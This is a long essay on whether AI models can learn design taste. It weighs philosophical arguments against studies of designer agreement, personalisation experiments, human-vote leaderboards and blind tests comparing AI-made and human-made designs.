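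The other argument is that great design needs novelty and a knowledge of the culture. Novelty by itself is easy, since a page with its buttons scattered at random is new. It is harder to make something new that people come to like, and preference data is bad at capturing this because a person who compares two screens for a few seconds records a first impression. If a design takes a week to get used to, people choose the more familiar one, and the model learns to make designs like that.

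A second difficulty is that good taste changes with the culture. Celine Nguyen writes that once a preference takes over, a backlash usually follows. Web gradients may be a small example. If models learn that gradients look modern and put them on thousands of websites, gradients start to look tacky, and last year's votes no longer predict this year's. A designer who spends all day looking at other people's websites can sense that change coming.

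She also discusses where new ideas come from. When she became a product designer, she kept scrolling through pictures of avant-garde Belgian fashion from the 1990s, though screenshots of business software would have been more obviously useful. The mathematician June Huh dropped out of high school to write poetry, and a collaborator sees the influence of that detour in the beauty of his mathematics. Models have taken in fashion and poetry too, along with everything else, but she thinks they lack selectivity. Court papers suggest that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books, yet Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't written a short story she enjoys more than one by Lydia Davis. That is a severe test, which most published authors would also fail.

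This part of the practical view looks stronger than the part about grading, though probably not permanently. A company can collect new votes every month, follow users for weeks instead of seconds, and have a model read designers' complaints. Each shortens the delay between a change in taste and the model's response. People who live in the culture may keep a head start, which matters a lot in fashion-conscious work, but that head start can shrink.

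The claims also keep shifting. In *AI Can Design the Box*, a Newsweek opinion piece from December 2026, John Marovino admits that a year earlier he would have said AI couldn't design packaging for consumer brands. He now says it can produce several first concepts in under an hour, work that might once have taken four or five designers several weeks. He sees the remaining human advantage as understanding why a shopper would choose the box. He may be right, but anyone who says "models execute and people choose" should say in advance what a model would have to do to change their mind.

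### Practice, gut feeling and a life

The principled view is that people develop taste by practising a craft. In *But where does taste come from?*, Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) responds to the Rubin comparison. She argues that Rubin and Steve Jobs could rely on judgment because they were choosing among the work of practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves. Somebody directing a language model has no such help, because "your practitioner is the averages." That person needs exceptional taste of their own, which people develop by trying things and failing, finding that they dislike what they expected to like, having a lucky accident, or working around a weakness until the workaround becomes their style.

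Lemmer-Webber also thinks AI tools can erode taste, and cites a blogger whose essay, "Taste Is All That's Left", struck many readers as machine-written. The blogger was appalled on rereading it, and explained that the models' cadence had sunk in after a year of reading their prose and working with them every day. The account is easy to believe, but it comes from one person and shows a change in their writing more clearly than a change in their judgment.

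On the practical view, people should leave the making to models and keep the choosing. But if Lemmer-Webber is right, people learn to choose by making things, so this arrangement might work well for designers who already have twenty years of practice and badly for those who start now.

This argument is weaker as a case that models can't acquire taste, because it describes the route that people take, which may not be the only one. Looking is also a large part of how people acquire taste. Celine Nguyen spent much of her adolescence scrolling through concert posters, Japanese fashion magazines and foreign websites, and later got regular feedback from teachers and colleagues. She notes that this sounds uncomfortably like the way a company trains a model. The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026) describes a class that teaches taste to technology workers with similar homework: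 every Wes Anderson film, an hour a day on Pinterest, and a year's work on one's personal style.

Models even get something like practice, since in reinforcement learning they make page after page and a scorer rates each one. The scorer supplies the verdict, whereas Lemmer-Webber's craftsperson discovers it in their own reaction. That difference may matter a great deal for what taste is, but it matters less for how the pages look. Lemmer-Webber partly concedes this by predicting that models will absorb any good work people make without AI.

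In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, the artist Ahmad Moussa (2026) writes that he can't explain his own choices. He judges a piece by whether it brings him joy, and thinks that having to justify each step would stop him from making anything. "How can I encode something that I can’t really put into words?" he asks. He suspects this is why he has struggled to work with AI agents. To instruct them, he has to know roughly what he wants, and he usually finds that out by making the piece.

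That is a real obstacle to prompts and rubrics, which need words, but much less of one to learning from choices. Moussa's better point is that he may discover what he likes halfway through a piece. If so, no preference existed beforehand to record, and a vote between two finished pieces misses the moment when he changed course. A recording of the whole process might capture some of it. Moussa doesn't rule this out, and reports that a few ways of working with agents have gone well for him.

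In *Tasty AI*, M.G. Siegler imagines a machine that has generated endless versions of *Don Quixote* and has to pick the definitive one. He says it would go back to its data, while a person would follow a gut instinct about how one version made them feel, which he calls taste. He also points out that people booking a family holiday often choose a hotel because it looks nice, without being able to say what they mean by that. An AI would accept the explanation but not understand it, he says, perhaps because it hasn't lived and has no memories that affect how a photograph feels.

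Siegler's essay also contains the basis for a reply. He points out that people have always let travel agents and assistants choose for them, and that they can find out whether an agent's taste matches their own. Those agents haven't lived their clients' lives, but they only need to guess well, and a client can check that after a trip or two. Siegler was already doing this with chatbots. He was paying for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see which suited him best, and Claude was ahead. That comparison would make little sense if the chatbots had no taste to compare.

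Brief draws the strongest conclusion from the fact that models have no life of their own. It argues that taste requires someone with a body, a history and something to lose, so a thing with no stake can't tell us what's beautiful. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if "tell us" means predict what we'll find beautiful, since a computer can predict things it doesn't experience, such as rain.

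Brief makes a better argument, that the reason a design is good often isn't visible in it. Brutalist buildings answered a postwar housing problem and rejected an older taste for ornament, and nobody could work that out from a photograph of grey concrete. This counts against a scorer that sees only screenshots, but less so against a language model that has read the architectural history. Even that model might apply the history to the wrong building.

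### Judging for yourself

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gave the most careful version of the principled view in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), before this debate began. The paper starts with a puzzle. People argue about films and paintings as though there were a right answer, and when they want the right answer about a medicine, they take a doctor's word for it. Yet it seems wrong to call a piano solo brilliantly complex only because a jazz expert said so.

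One explanation is that people have to see or hear a work before they can judge it. Nguyen thinks this is incomplete, and uses an imaginary museum visitor called Brandon to show why. Brandon looks at every painting his audio guide tells him to, finds each detail it mentions, and agrees with it only after seeing the quality it describes. He has seen the paintings, and his opinions are reliable enough that Nguyen would act on them. But in a lifetime of looking at art, he never chooses where to look or what to make of what he sees.

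Nguyen contrasts him with Kate, who thinks hard about every film she watches but also makes claims about films she hasn't seen, based on the director's earlier work. Some of her claims are unfounded, but her life with films is still much richer than his.

Nguyen explains the difference with games. Some players want to win, while others take up the goal of winning because they enjoy the struggle. Someone who runs a marathon for the struggle wouldn't take a taxi to the finish line. Appreciating art is like the second case. People do try to get the judgment right, but the value lies in the looking, comparing and rethinking this requires, and taking the answer from an expert skips that process. Nguyen adds that if scholars published a conclusive reading of *Ulysses* that settled every question, he would feel sad and wouldn't want to read it.

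He restated the view in *Art as a Shelter from Science*. A reply accepts that appreciation is the purpose of the practice but denies that anyone needs a game-like reversal of motives to pursue it. The two positions have much the same implication for AI, which is that a model can't appreciate a painting on someone's behalf any more than another person can.

A person who lets a model choose their music, their clothes and the pictures on their wall would be in Brandon's position even if every choice were excellent. *No shortcuts*, an essay in the design magazine It's Nice That, raises a similar concern about professionals, and distinguishes designers who treat AI as a collaborator from those who defer to it as an oracle.

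But Nguyen's argument is compatible with almost everything Benji Taylor claimed. Brandon's borrowed judgments are good, so a source can be trustworthy on matters of taste. A reward model that scores new pages from patterns in old votes resembles Kate when she makes a prediction about a film she hasn't seen, but it lacks the pleasure she takes in watching other films. Nguyen also accepts that people can take recommendations about what to see. His account covers only appreciation, and he says that art historians, who want correct conclusions, should sometimes defer to others.

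A company choosing a sign-up page is closer to the historian than to the museum visitor. It wants the page that works, and nobody on the team needs to find the choice rewarding. Nguyen says that people in science settle for "indirect" autonomy, where they don't need to understand the reasons for a conclusion as long as they have good reasons to trust its source. A design team would meet that standard if it checked a model's picks against what users later preferred and relied on the model only where it did well.

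In its most defensible form, the principled view is that a model doesn't appreciate anything, even if it can predict what people like or make things they like. Lemmer-Webber, Siegler and Brief express doubts about the quality of what models choose and make, but those doubts are about performance, and people can settle them by looking at the work.

### What buyers and users can judge

The obvious reply to the principled view is that buyers and users judge the result, not the maker's experience. Someone signing up for a payments service needs a clear and pleasant page. They don't know whether the person who placed the button spent years learning the craft, and would gain nothing from knowing.

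Marovino's packaging is a good test because, he says, shoppers give a box of cereal only a few seconds. He argues that AI has mastered producing a design but not understanding why a consumer would choose it, and that it struggles with context, such as how a package will look beside its competitors. Understanding helps a designer come up with the next idea, but a manufacturer can compare two boxes by putting them on a shelf and counting the sales, whether or not the maker of the better box understood why shoppers chose it. Human designers have to pass that test too, and their explanations of why shoppers buy things are sometimes wrong.

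Chayka's answer to this is that life online has become so polluted and overstimulating that it has "warped our ability to exercise taste at all". He uses this to explain a New York Times poll that asked readers to choose between passages from well-known literature and passages written by AI, in which nearly half preferred the AI's. The result could also mean that AI now writes very well. Chayka could be right, but if any vote for AI work shows that the voters' taste has decayed, no vote could ever count in AI's favour. And if people's taste has decayed that badly, it is a poor basis for the practical view.

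A narrower and stronger objection to the reply is that people don't always choose what is good for them, or even what they would choose on reflection. A sign-up page that hides a fee may win every comparison with one that states it plainly. A conscientious designer would refuse to make the page that hides the fee, using judgment that the votes don't contain. This is more a reason to care about who sets the goal and who is responsible for the outcome than a reason to think the designer has better taste.

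The reply also fails where the maker's experience is part of what people are buying. Memoir readers want the events to have happened to someone, and a quilt from a grandmother is worth more than an identical one from a factory. For such things the principled view matters commercially, because improving a model can't give it that experience. Interface design is mostly different, since few people care about the experience of whoever made a settings menu.

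## Whether people agree enough about design for a model to learn it

A model can learn from people's choices only if those choices have something in common. If one skilled designer picks a short sign-up page and another picks a long one, and neither is mistaken, a model can't agree with both. Anyone who talks about "human taste" as a single thing is assuming that people don't disagree like this too often.

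In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume granted that people react to art very differently, but thought that some judge it better because they have practised, compared many works and put their prejudices aside. Such judges tend to agree, and Hume took their joint verdict as the standard. In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of French people to argue that taste follows class and education, and that people use it to set themselves apart from those below them. Both accounts give some reason to expect trained designers to agree, Hume's because they have practised and Bourdieu's because they have had similar schooling.

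### How often designers agree

For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers to compare phone screens made by GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time. The models made 400 screens, four for each of 100 descriptions. Every designer judged the same 600 pairs, making 12,000 comparisons in total.

On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, was 0.25. Designers agreed 72% of the time on forms but 54% to 57% on login screens, so agreement on the sign-up page from the earlier example could be near either level.

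Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. GPT-5 sorted the explanations and found four recurring disagreements:

- whether a screen should be sparse or show more information at once
- whether it should be light and neutral or dark and saturated
- whether large photos and illustrations add warmth or get in the way
- whether one main button should dominate or more features should be visible

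Neither side looks simply wrong in any of these cases. Hume also thought that equally good judges could disagree because their temperaments differed, and that nobody was to blame for it. When the designers saw the split pairs again, they kept 92.7% of their original choices. That suggests they weren't picking at random, although seeing their first choices made it easier to be consistent.

The judges' expertise is less clear. The 2025 paper describes them as 20 professionals with at least a year's experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same agreement figures, evidently from the same data, but describes the participants as ranging from students who had taken an introductory design course to people with design-related jobs. A defender of Hume could say that some of them hadn't practised enough.

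Agreement isn't much higher among more experienced judges, though. In *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional designers, each with at least three years in the industry, scored 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They worked from shared written guidelines and 40 example pages showing what each score meant, but alpha still ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. Scoring pages and choosing between pairs are different tasks, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.25, but they are still low for people who had just studied the same examples.

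Judging screenshots also doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with design backgrounds compared websites they could click through. Alpha was 0.31 on the pairs that more than one of them judged.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, rank four versions of posters, logos and other graphics, each version made by a different image generator. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly. This means that two designers put a pair of versions in the same order 55% to 61% of the time. That is roughly how often people agreed in older data when the team applied the same method, at about 57% for ranking sushi and 61% for rating films.

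### Noise or rival camps

Low agreement could mean that designers share a weak common taste with individual quirks, or that they belong to camps with opposite tastes. The distinction matters for training because a single model can learn a weak common taste but would have to average the tastes of opposing camps.

Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these apart by looking for loops, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The designers' rankings produced a loop in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the criterion, compared with about 21% expected from random rankings. The team concluded that there were no camps and that one pooled model should work better than several.

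The low rate of loops shows that the rankings weren't random, but it can't rule out camps. If three of the five designers like minimal posters and two like ornate ones, the majority always follows the three, whose order is consistent, so there are no loops even though the group is deeply divided. Loops would become common only with three or more camps whose preferences happened to run in a circle. With five designers in a group, smaller camps would be hard to detect by any method.

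### The most a model could get right

The figures in *DesignPref* have a simple interpretation. Imagine that judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, and that the left and right screens win equally often overall. Two judges chosen at random agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority. The calculation below gives the chance of that, then corrects it for the 50% agreement that coin tosses would produce:

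$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.625 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.25$$

Peng and colleagues found almost exactly these figures. If a model has to predict the next judge's pick without knowing who the judge is, its best strategy is to always name the majority's favourite, which is right 75% of the time. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the judge rather than the screens.

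In practice, people agree more on some pairs than on others, which lowers the ceiling. If everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two judges would still agree 62.5% of the time, but the best possible model would also be right only 62.5% of the time. The ceiling for these designers lies in between. They agreed with the majority 66.9% of the time when they called one screen "better" and 77.7% of the time when they called it "much better". Weighting those figures by how often they used each answer gives a ceiling of about 70%.

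This ceiling applies only to predicting individuals. A model predicting which screen wins the vote could in principle get every pair right, including those where the vote is 11 to 9. The ceiling doesn't apply to average scores either. Deng and colleagues found that a single designer's score had a reliability of about 0.37, while the average of three designers' scores had a reliability of 0.64. By the standard formula for averaging, using ten designers per page would raise it to about 0.85. So designers can disagree a good deal and still have a group average that is stable enough for a model to learn.

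Models haven't reached even the lower ceiling. Peng and colleagues trained a model on the pooled choices of all 20 designers, and it predicted individual designers' choices on new pairs 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 got 57.7% without training on their choices. For the graphics in *TASTE*, nine existing models matched the majority of the five designers at most 54% of the time, and a small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%. Disagreement among people therefore explains only part of the models' low accuracy.

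### A model of one person's taste

If the model lacks information about who is judging, the obvious remedy is to provide it. In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues also trained a separate model for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices. These models were right 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pooled model, which was trained on 20 times as many choices. The difference is about three more correct answers on each designer's 120 test pairs. This small gain suggests that pooling the data hid something about each designer.

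Few people would sit through hundreds of comparisons to set up an app, so the 2026 study tried to learn someone's taste from eight. The method treats a new person as a mixture of earlier ones. At first, all the earlier people count equally. The software then shows the newcomer the pair of screens whose answer should reveal most about which of them the newcomer resembles. After each answer, it updates their weights with Bayes' rule:

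$$\text{new weight of } d \;\propto\; \text{old weight of } d \times P(\text{this answer} \mid d)$$

Here d is one of the earlier people. Suppose there are only two, Ana and Ben, each with a weight of one half. The newcomer picks a dark screen, which Ana would have picked with probability 0.8 and Ben with 0.4. Ana's weight rises to two thirds and Ben's falls to one third. After eight answers, which take two or three minutes, the software can judge a new pair. It finds the 100 most similar pairs in its records and combines the earlier people's answers to them, giving Ana's more weight than Ben's.

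With equal weights, before the newcomer had answered anything, this method predicted the newcomer's choices correctly 61.1% of the time. After eight answers it reached only 62.1%, so nearly all of its accuracy came from what the newcomer had in common with everybody else. Even without personal information, it did slightly better than the one-designer models of 2025, though the two tests may not have been identical. That weakens the earlier result, because pooling the data better improved predictions more than personalisation had.

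The gain was similarly small for pictures. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a personalised model predicted users' choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for a strong general model.

Peng and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which 12 new people described their taste in writing and made the eight choices. GPT-5.2 used the written description to produce 16 versions of each requested screen, and different methods each picked the best one from the same 16. In blind comparisons, the personalised model's picks won 60% of the time, while the picks of a language model that had read the person's description won 51%.

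This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn taste from choices instead of descriptions. A participant might ask for minimal screens and then choose a crowded one because it made browsing easier. But the test didn't include a version of the winning model that ignored the eight choices. Since those choices added only one percentage point in the earlier test, the model may have won mostly because it had learned what the first 20 people liked.

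### Writing taste into an instruction file

Designers have been trying a more direct approach by writing down their taste and giving it to the model. Anthropic's Claude can load a "skill", a folder of instructions and reference files that it reads before a relevant task. Anthropic's *Elevate Claude's design using Skills* includes a sample request for a skill that makes Claude think "like a design director who wouldn't accept generic output". Claude writes the file itself, so unless the user adds a lot, the file mostly reflects the taste Claude already had.

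Felix Lee, who runs ADPList, a mentoring platform for designers, wanted to build a skill that contained his own taste. He talked about building with AI in a March 2026 interview, *How to Design and Code with Claude Code and Figma MCP* (Yang, 2026). According to *Design Taste, Craft, and Point of View* (2026), a page of online notes that draws on the interview, he had spent four hours a day on the skill for more than two weeks. "It's just been really hard," he said, adding, "I don't think it's impossible but let's see."

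According to *Felix Lee* (2026), from the same set of notes, Lee had built three products with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and thought it beat its rivals on taste. But he found that the model treats everything as high quality. A rule like "avoid slop" helps only a reader who can already recognise slop, and that reader hardly needs it.

The designer Emil Kowalski has had more success, probably because his rules are more specific. For example, things that pop up on a screen seem to come out of nowhere if they grow from nothing, so he starts them at a larger size. He compares this to a deflated balloon, which still has a shape. An agent can follow this rule without any feeling for movement. Kowalski writes in *Agents with Taste* that "almost every 'taste' decision has a logical reason if you look close enough."

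Rules like that have limits. Tuomas Artman, Linear's chief technology officer, described a test in which one of the company's design engineers had AI agents build a series of animations. According to the notes, the agents made technically correct choices, but every animation felt slightly too fast, too slow or unnatural, and the engineer had to adjust each one by hand. Kowalski himself leaves the more creative work to the designer. His rules and the eight choices in Peng and colleagues' study probably capture different things, since a designer can explain the reason for a rule but may not know why one dark screen is better than another.

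In one respect, a brand's style is easier for a model to learn than a person's taste. When two designers at a company disagree about a shade of blue, their boss can settle it, and everyone who works on the brand then treats that decision as correct. A model that learns the house style has no disagreement to average over, at least until a new boss changes the style.

### What Taylor could mean by human taste

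In its most modest sense, "human taste" means a shared minimum standard of competence, and people agree about that much more than the studies of close calls suggest. Gao and colleagues asked people which of two designs looked more polished. People chose the higher-scoring design 67% of the time when the scores were nearly tied and 94% of the time when they were far apart. The 94% figure means that two people must have agreed in at least 87% of those cases. Agreement is also high on questions with a checkable answer. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two professional designers agreed 93% to 96% of the time on whether images showed the same subject and whether a set of designs was consistent.

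If Taylor meant that models are learning to tell competent work from bad work, disagreement among designers doesn't count against the claim. Peng and colleagues' pairs came from two strong models that were told to check their own work. This had probably removed many of the obvious failures, so the designers were disagreeing about what remained.

He could also have meant the average taste of some group. A model could learn that too, but it depends on the group and may not be anyone's actual taste. Suppose 60% of people take the more popular side on each of the four disagreements in *DesignPref*, and that each person's four answers are independent of one another. Then 13% would take the popular side on all four. A screen that followed the majority every time would be sparse, light, plain and built around one button, and 87% of people would want to change something about it. In the notes that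 describe Lee's attempt, Figma's Dylan Field suggests that if everyone agrees with a designer's point of view, the designer probably doesn't have much of one.

The evidence that a model can learn design taste is weakest for the taste of one person. Knowing who was judging improved predictions by one to three percentage points in these studies, and Lee couldn't get his own taste into a file. But Peng and colleagues trained each one-designer model on only 360 choices, all between AI-made phone screens. A model trained on something like the folder of images Taylor saved as a teenager might learn considerably more about that person's taste.

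## How AI design fares when people judge it

Designers often disagree, so a model's accuracy at picking the better design means little without a human score for comparison. In the phone-screen study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy of 57.7% looks less poor given that two designers agreed with each other 62.4% of the time.

### How well models predict people's choices

The gap looks much wider in the poster and logo rankings that Zhu and colleagues collected. A single designer agreed with the majority of a five-person group 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the best existing model and 61% for the model trained on the designers' choices.

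But the 74% overstates how well the designers agree, because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would each match the majority 69% of the time. The designers were unanimous on 17% of the pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. These figures imply that a designer would match the majority of the *other four* about 64% of the time, leaving out ties. By that measure, the trained model is close to a designer's level and the existing models are well below it.

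Some of the existing models barely took the designs into account. Zhu and colleagues showed six of them each pair of posters twice, swapping the two images the second time. The models chose the same position both times, and therefore a different poster, in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. On the remaining pairs, they agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. All six were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

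Larger models did better in the web-page study by Deng and colleagues, where the task was to predict the average score that about three designers gave a page. For seven leading models, including xAI's Grok 4.6, the rank correlation with the designers' scores was between 0.50 and 0.57. The reliability figures from the same study (0.37 for one designer, 0.64 for an average of three) give a rough human baseline. The expected correlation between one designer's scores and the average of three others is

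$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.64} \approx 0.49$$

On this measure, the models predict designers' average opinion about as well as another designer would. This is probably the best evidence for Benji Taylor's claim, taken literally, that models are picking up what people like.

It's less clear that the models detect the flaws that designers would. Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged some pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or typography, and had two of Alibaba's Qwen models score them again. The overall score didn't change for about 85% of the damaged pages. When models were shown a damaged page beside the original, Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged one 91% of the time and Grok 4.6 did so 81% of the time. When they then had to name every kind of damage and mark every affected area, Claude got everything right in 24.7% of cases and Grok in 2.9%. Some of that difficulty lies in drawing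 accurate boxes, which has little to do with taste, but reviewing a design also requires saying what is wrong with it.

Part of the problem may be that models misread images. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. A model that misreads where a button is can't judge whether it's in the right place. Still, the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so they usually see what is there.

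AI judges agree with designers more often when they score work against detailed criteria. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eleven models designed app screens in Figma. Designers chose between pairs of results without knowing which model had made which, and three AI judges scored the same work. The judges agreed with the designers' choices 65.6% of the time when they gave a single overall mark, 71.2% when they scored six broad areas, and 76.6% when they used 22 detailed criteria.

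That last figure is higher than the rate at which Peng's designers agreed with one another, but the pairs were probably easier to judge. In Huang and colleagues' test, the weakest model won only 14% of its comparisons and the strongest won 78%, so many of the pairs must have included a good design and a poor one. Two of the three AI judges were also among the eleven models tested.

AI judges are better at ranking models than at choosing between two particular designs. With the 22 criteria, they put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order as the designers did, because errors on individual designs tend to cancel out over 84 tasks. That averaging doesn't help a designer choosing between two drafts of a sign-up page. Rankings are also less reliable when models are close in quality. In *UXBench* (2026), AI judges rated the top models nearly equal, while six people with experience in interface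 design or web development saw clear differences between them.

In *PerceptUI* (2026), every AI judge that worked from screenshots agreed poorly with people's choices between generated web pages. The researchers suggest that some choices depended on how the page behaved or whether it did what the user had asked, which a screenshot can't fully show.

### How human-vote leaderboards work

The most common test of making is a human-vote leaderboard, a ranking of AI models built from people's choices between two unlabelled outputs.

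Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known leaderboard for AI-built websites. A user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user votes for the better one. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users still see sites with errors, so a vote can reflect both how a site looks and whether it works.

Design Arena, a separate company, does the same for a wider range of work. On 20 November, Rozier (2026, *Web design*) counted 23 Design Arena boards, where ordinary internet users vote on websites, games, mobile apps, 3D objects and more. The Design Tools' *DesignArena* (2026) reports more than 30,000 contests. A model needs around 200 comparisons before its rating is reliable, according to Sacra's *design arena*.

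Both companies turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, the one that trainers use for reward models. They display the result on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64% of its contests with B. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. This formula differs from the earlier one only in its units, so the gap of 0.8 between the two sign-up pages becomes 139 Elo points and still gives 69%.

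The people who run these boards have had to correct them. Design Arena adopted its current method in October 2025 after finding an "oversight" in the old one. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, a milder version of the bias in Zhu's AI judges. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it adjusted the ratings on several boards to correct for this.

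### Grok's place, and what a rating leaves out

Anthropic models held the top three places on Arena's web development leaderboard in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, 凤凰网 reported. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1822 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1820, a tie within the margin of error. Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, was 29th with 1639. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer Claude Fable 5.2's site to Grok's 74% of the time, so the gap between them is smaller than Grok's rank suggests.

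These ratings only compare models with one another. If Arena added 500 points to every model's rating, the predicted win rates would stay the same. A model could rank first with pages that no professional would show a client, as long as its rivals' pages were worse.

In a study by Deng and colleagues, pages by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, won almost 80% of their contests with other models' pages but averaged only 3.18 out of 5 for looks. Grok 4.6 averaged 3.08. An AI judge decided the contests and gave the marks, which the team then adjusted to match designers' scoring habits. This kind of adjustment tends to pull marks towards the middle, so the best pages may deserve somewhat higher marks.

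Across all eleven models, Huang and colleagues' AI judges found too much empty space in 70% of the designs, uneven spacing or alignment in 65% and overlapping elements in 55%. A careful designer would fix an overlap before showing anyone the work. The team also trained a small Qwen model on records of a Claude model finding and repairing faults. In 100 comparisons, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the untrained version's twice, with eight ties. At this level, voters may be choosing largely on which design has fewer mistakes.

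### A blind test that includes human designers

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) compares AI models' designs with human designs. It uses 33 client briefs from Contra's freelance platform, each paired with a human design. In 4,311 blind votes, 68 professional designers chose between entries from 17 sources, with the human designs counted as one.

An unreleased system called Gestalt came first, winning 90% of its contests, and its rating implies that it would beat the human designs three times in four. The human designs came second with 74%, and Claude Fable 5.2 came third with 73%. Their ratings were 26 points apart, which implies that designers would choose the human design over Claude's about 54% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. Grok 4.7 came 15th, and its rating implies that it would lose to the human designs about 94% of the time.

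The table sets these ratings beside those from Arena. Only differences within a column mean anything, because each board has its own starting point.

| Entry | Arena web development, public votes | Contra Labs, designers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | – | 1931 |
| Human designers | – | 1739 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1822 | 1713 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1820 | 1691 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1745 | 1668 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1683 | 1663 |
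| GPT-6 Astra | 1764 | 1638 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1769 | 1366 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1639 | 1247 |

This is strong evidence that the best models can make designs that professionals like about as much as other professionals' work. It also conflicts with the view that models produce only average results. The voters were professionals, so the tastes of an untrained public can't explain the result.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It used only 33 briefs, with one human design for each, so the result depends heavily on which designers made them. Some voters may have recognised a design that was already online. The human designs were made for real clients, who may have insisted on things that other designers dislike. Contra sells creative professionals' judgments to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that those judgments matter. As long as Gestalt's makers stay anonymous, outsiders can't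 tell how much human selection went into its entries.

The two columns also put Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro in opposite order. On Arena, Gemini would beat Kimi 62% of the time, but among Contra's designers Kimi would win 85% of the time. The boards used different requests and possibly different model settings, which could explain some of the difference. The reversal is also consistent with Catanzaro's second-hand account of models that did worse with experts after training on public votes.

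### Musk's example, with the labels off

Musk's own evidence was songs he liked, but he presumably knew AI had made them, and his surprise suggests he had expected little. A blind test keeps such knowledge and expectations from affecting people's judgments.

The best-known figure comes from a late 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. Of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed to correctly identify which of three tracks were entirely AI-made. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail seven times out of eight, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo and colleagues gave listeners the easier task of comparing a human song with one made by the AI music generator Suno and picking out the AI one. Listeners did this more reliably when the two songs were similar, probably because there were fewer other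 differences to distract them.

Neither result shows that people like AI music. A listener may be unable to tell two dull songs apart, or may recognize the AI song by its voice and still prefer it. Musk's claim was about good taste, so the relevant test would be to play people unlabelled songs and ask which they would rather hear again.

People make the same mistake about web pages. In the Conffab talk *Most AI Products Aren't Very Good (Yet)*, Amanda, a product manager at the Australian AI lab MainCode, showed an audience two landing pages and asked which one AI had generated. Claude had made one from a single prompt, and a design engineer had curated the other with some help from AI. The audience was split. Amanda then argued that AI can't tell which option is worth choosing, but the show of hands didn't test that. It also didn't test whether the curated page was better, because nobody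 had asked the audience which page they preferred.

Labels can also change how much people like music. In *AI composer bias*, Shank and colleagues (2023) told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed the music they were about to rate. Listeners liked classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them, but the label made no difference for electronic music, possibly because listeners already expect it to sound mechanical.

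Some of the hostility to work labelled as AI is probably a reaction to the label. Musk's praise may be too, since someone who is excited about AI may like work more because of that label. These reactions aren't necessarily mistaken, because who made a song can be part of what people value in it, but a blind test can't measure that.

### Whether a score measures taste at all

A high leaderboard rank shows that people like a model's pages, but not that the model can tell a good page from a bad one, which is the other half of taste. Deng and colleagues tested how closely the two abilities go together by having models diagnose damaged pages and then repair them. Grok 4.6 repaired 70% of the pages but gave a complete diagnosis of only 2.9%. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 57.3% to 53.8% when the team withheld the screenshots and left it with the code and its earlier diagnosis. A model can apparently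 fix a page without seeing it, largely by tidying the code.

Using its own diagnosis raised Kimi K3's repair rate by 17 percentage points when it had correctly identified the damaged page and the kinds of damage, and lowered the rate by about as much when it had got them wrong. Predicting and making are therefore only loosely connected in these models, and a good score for one is weak evidence about the other.

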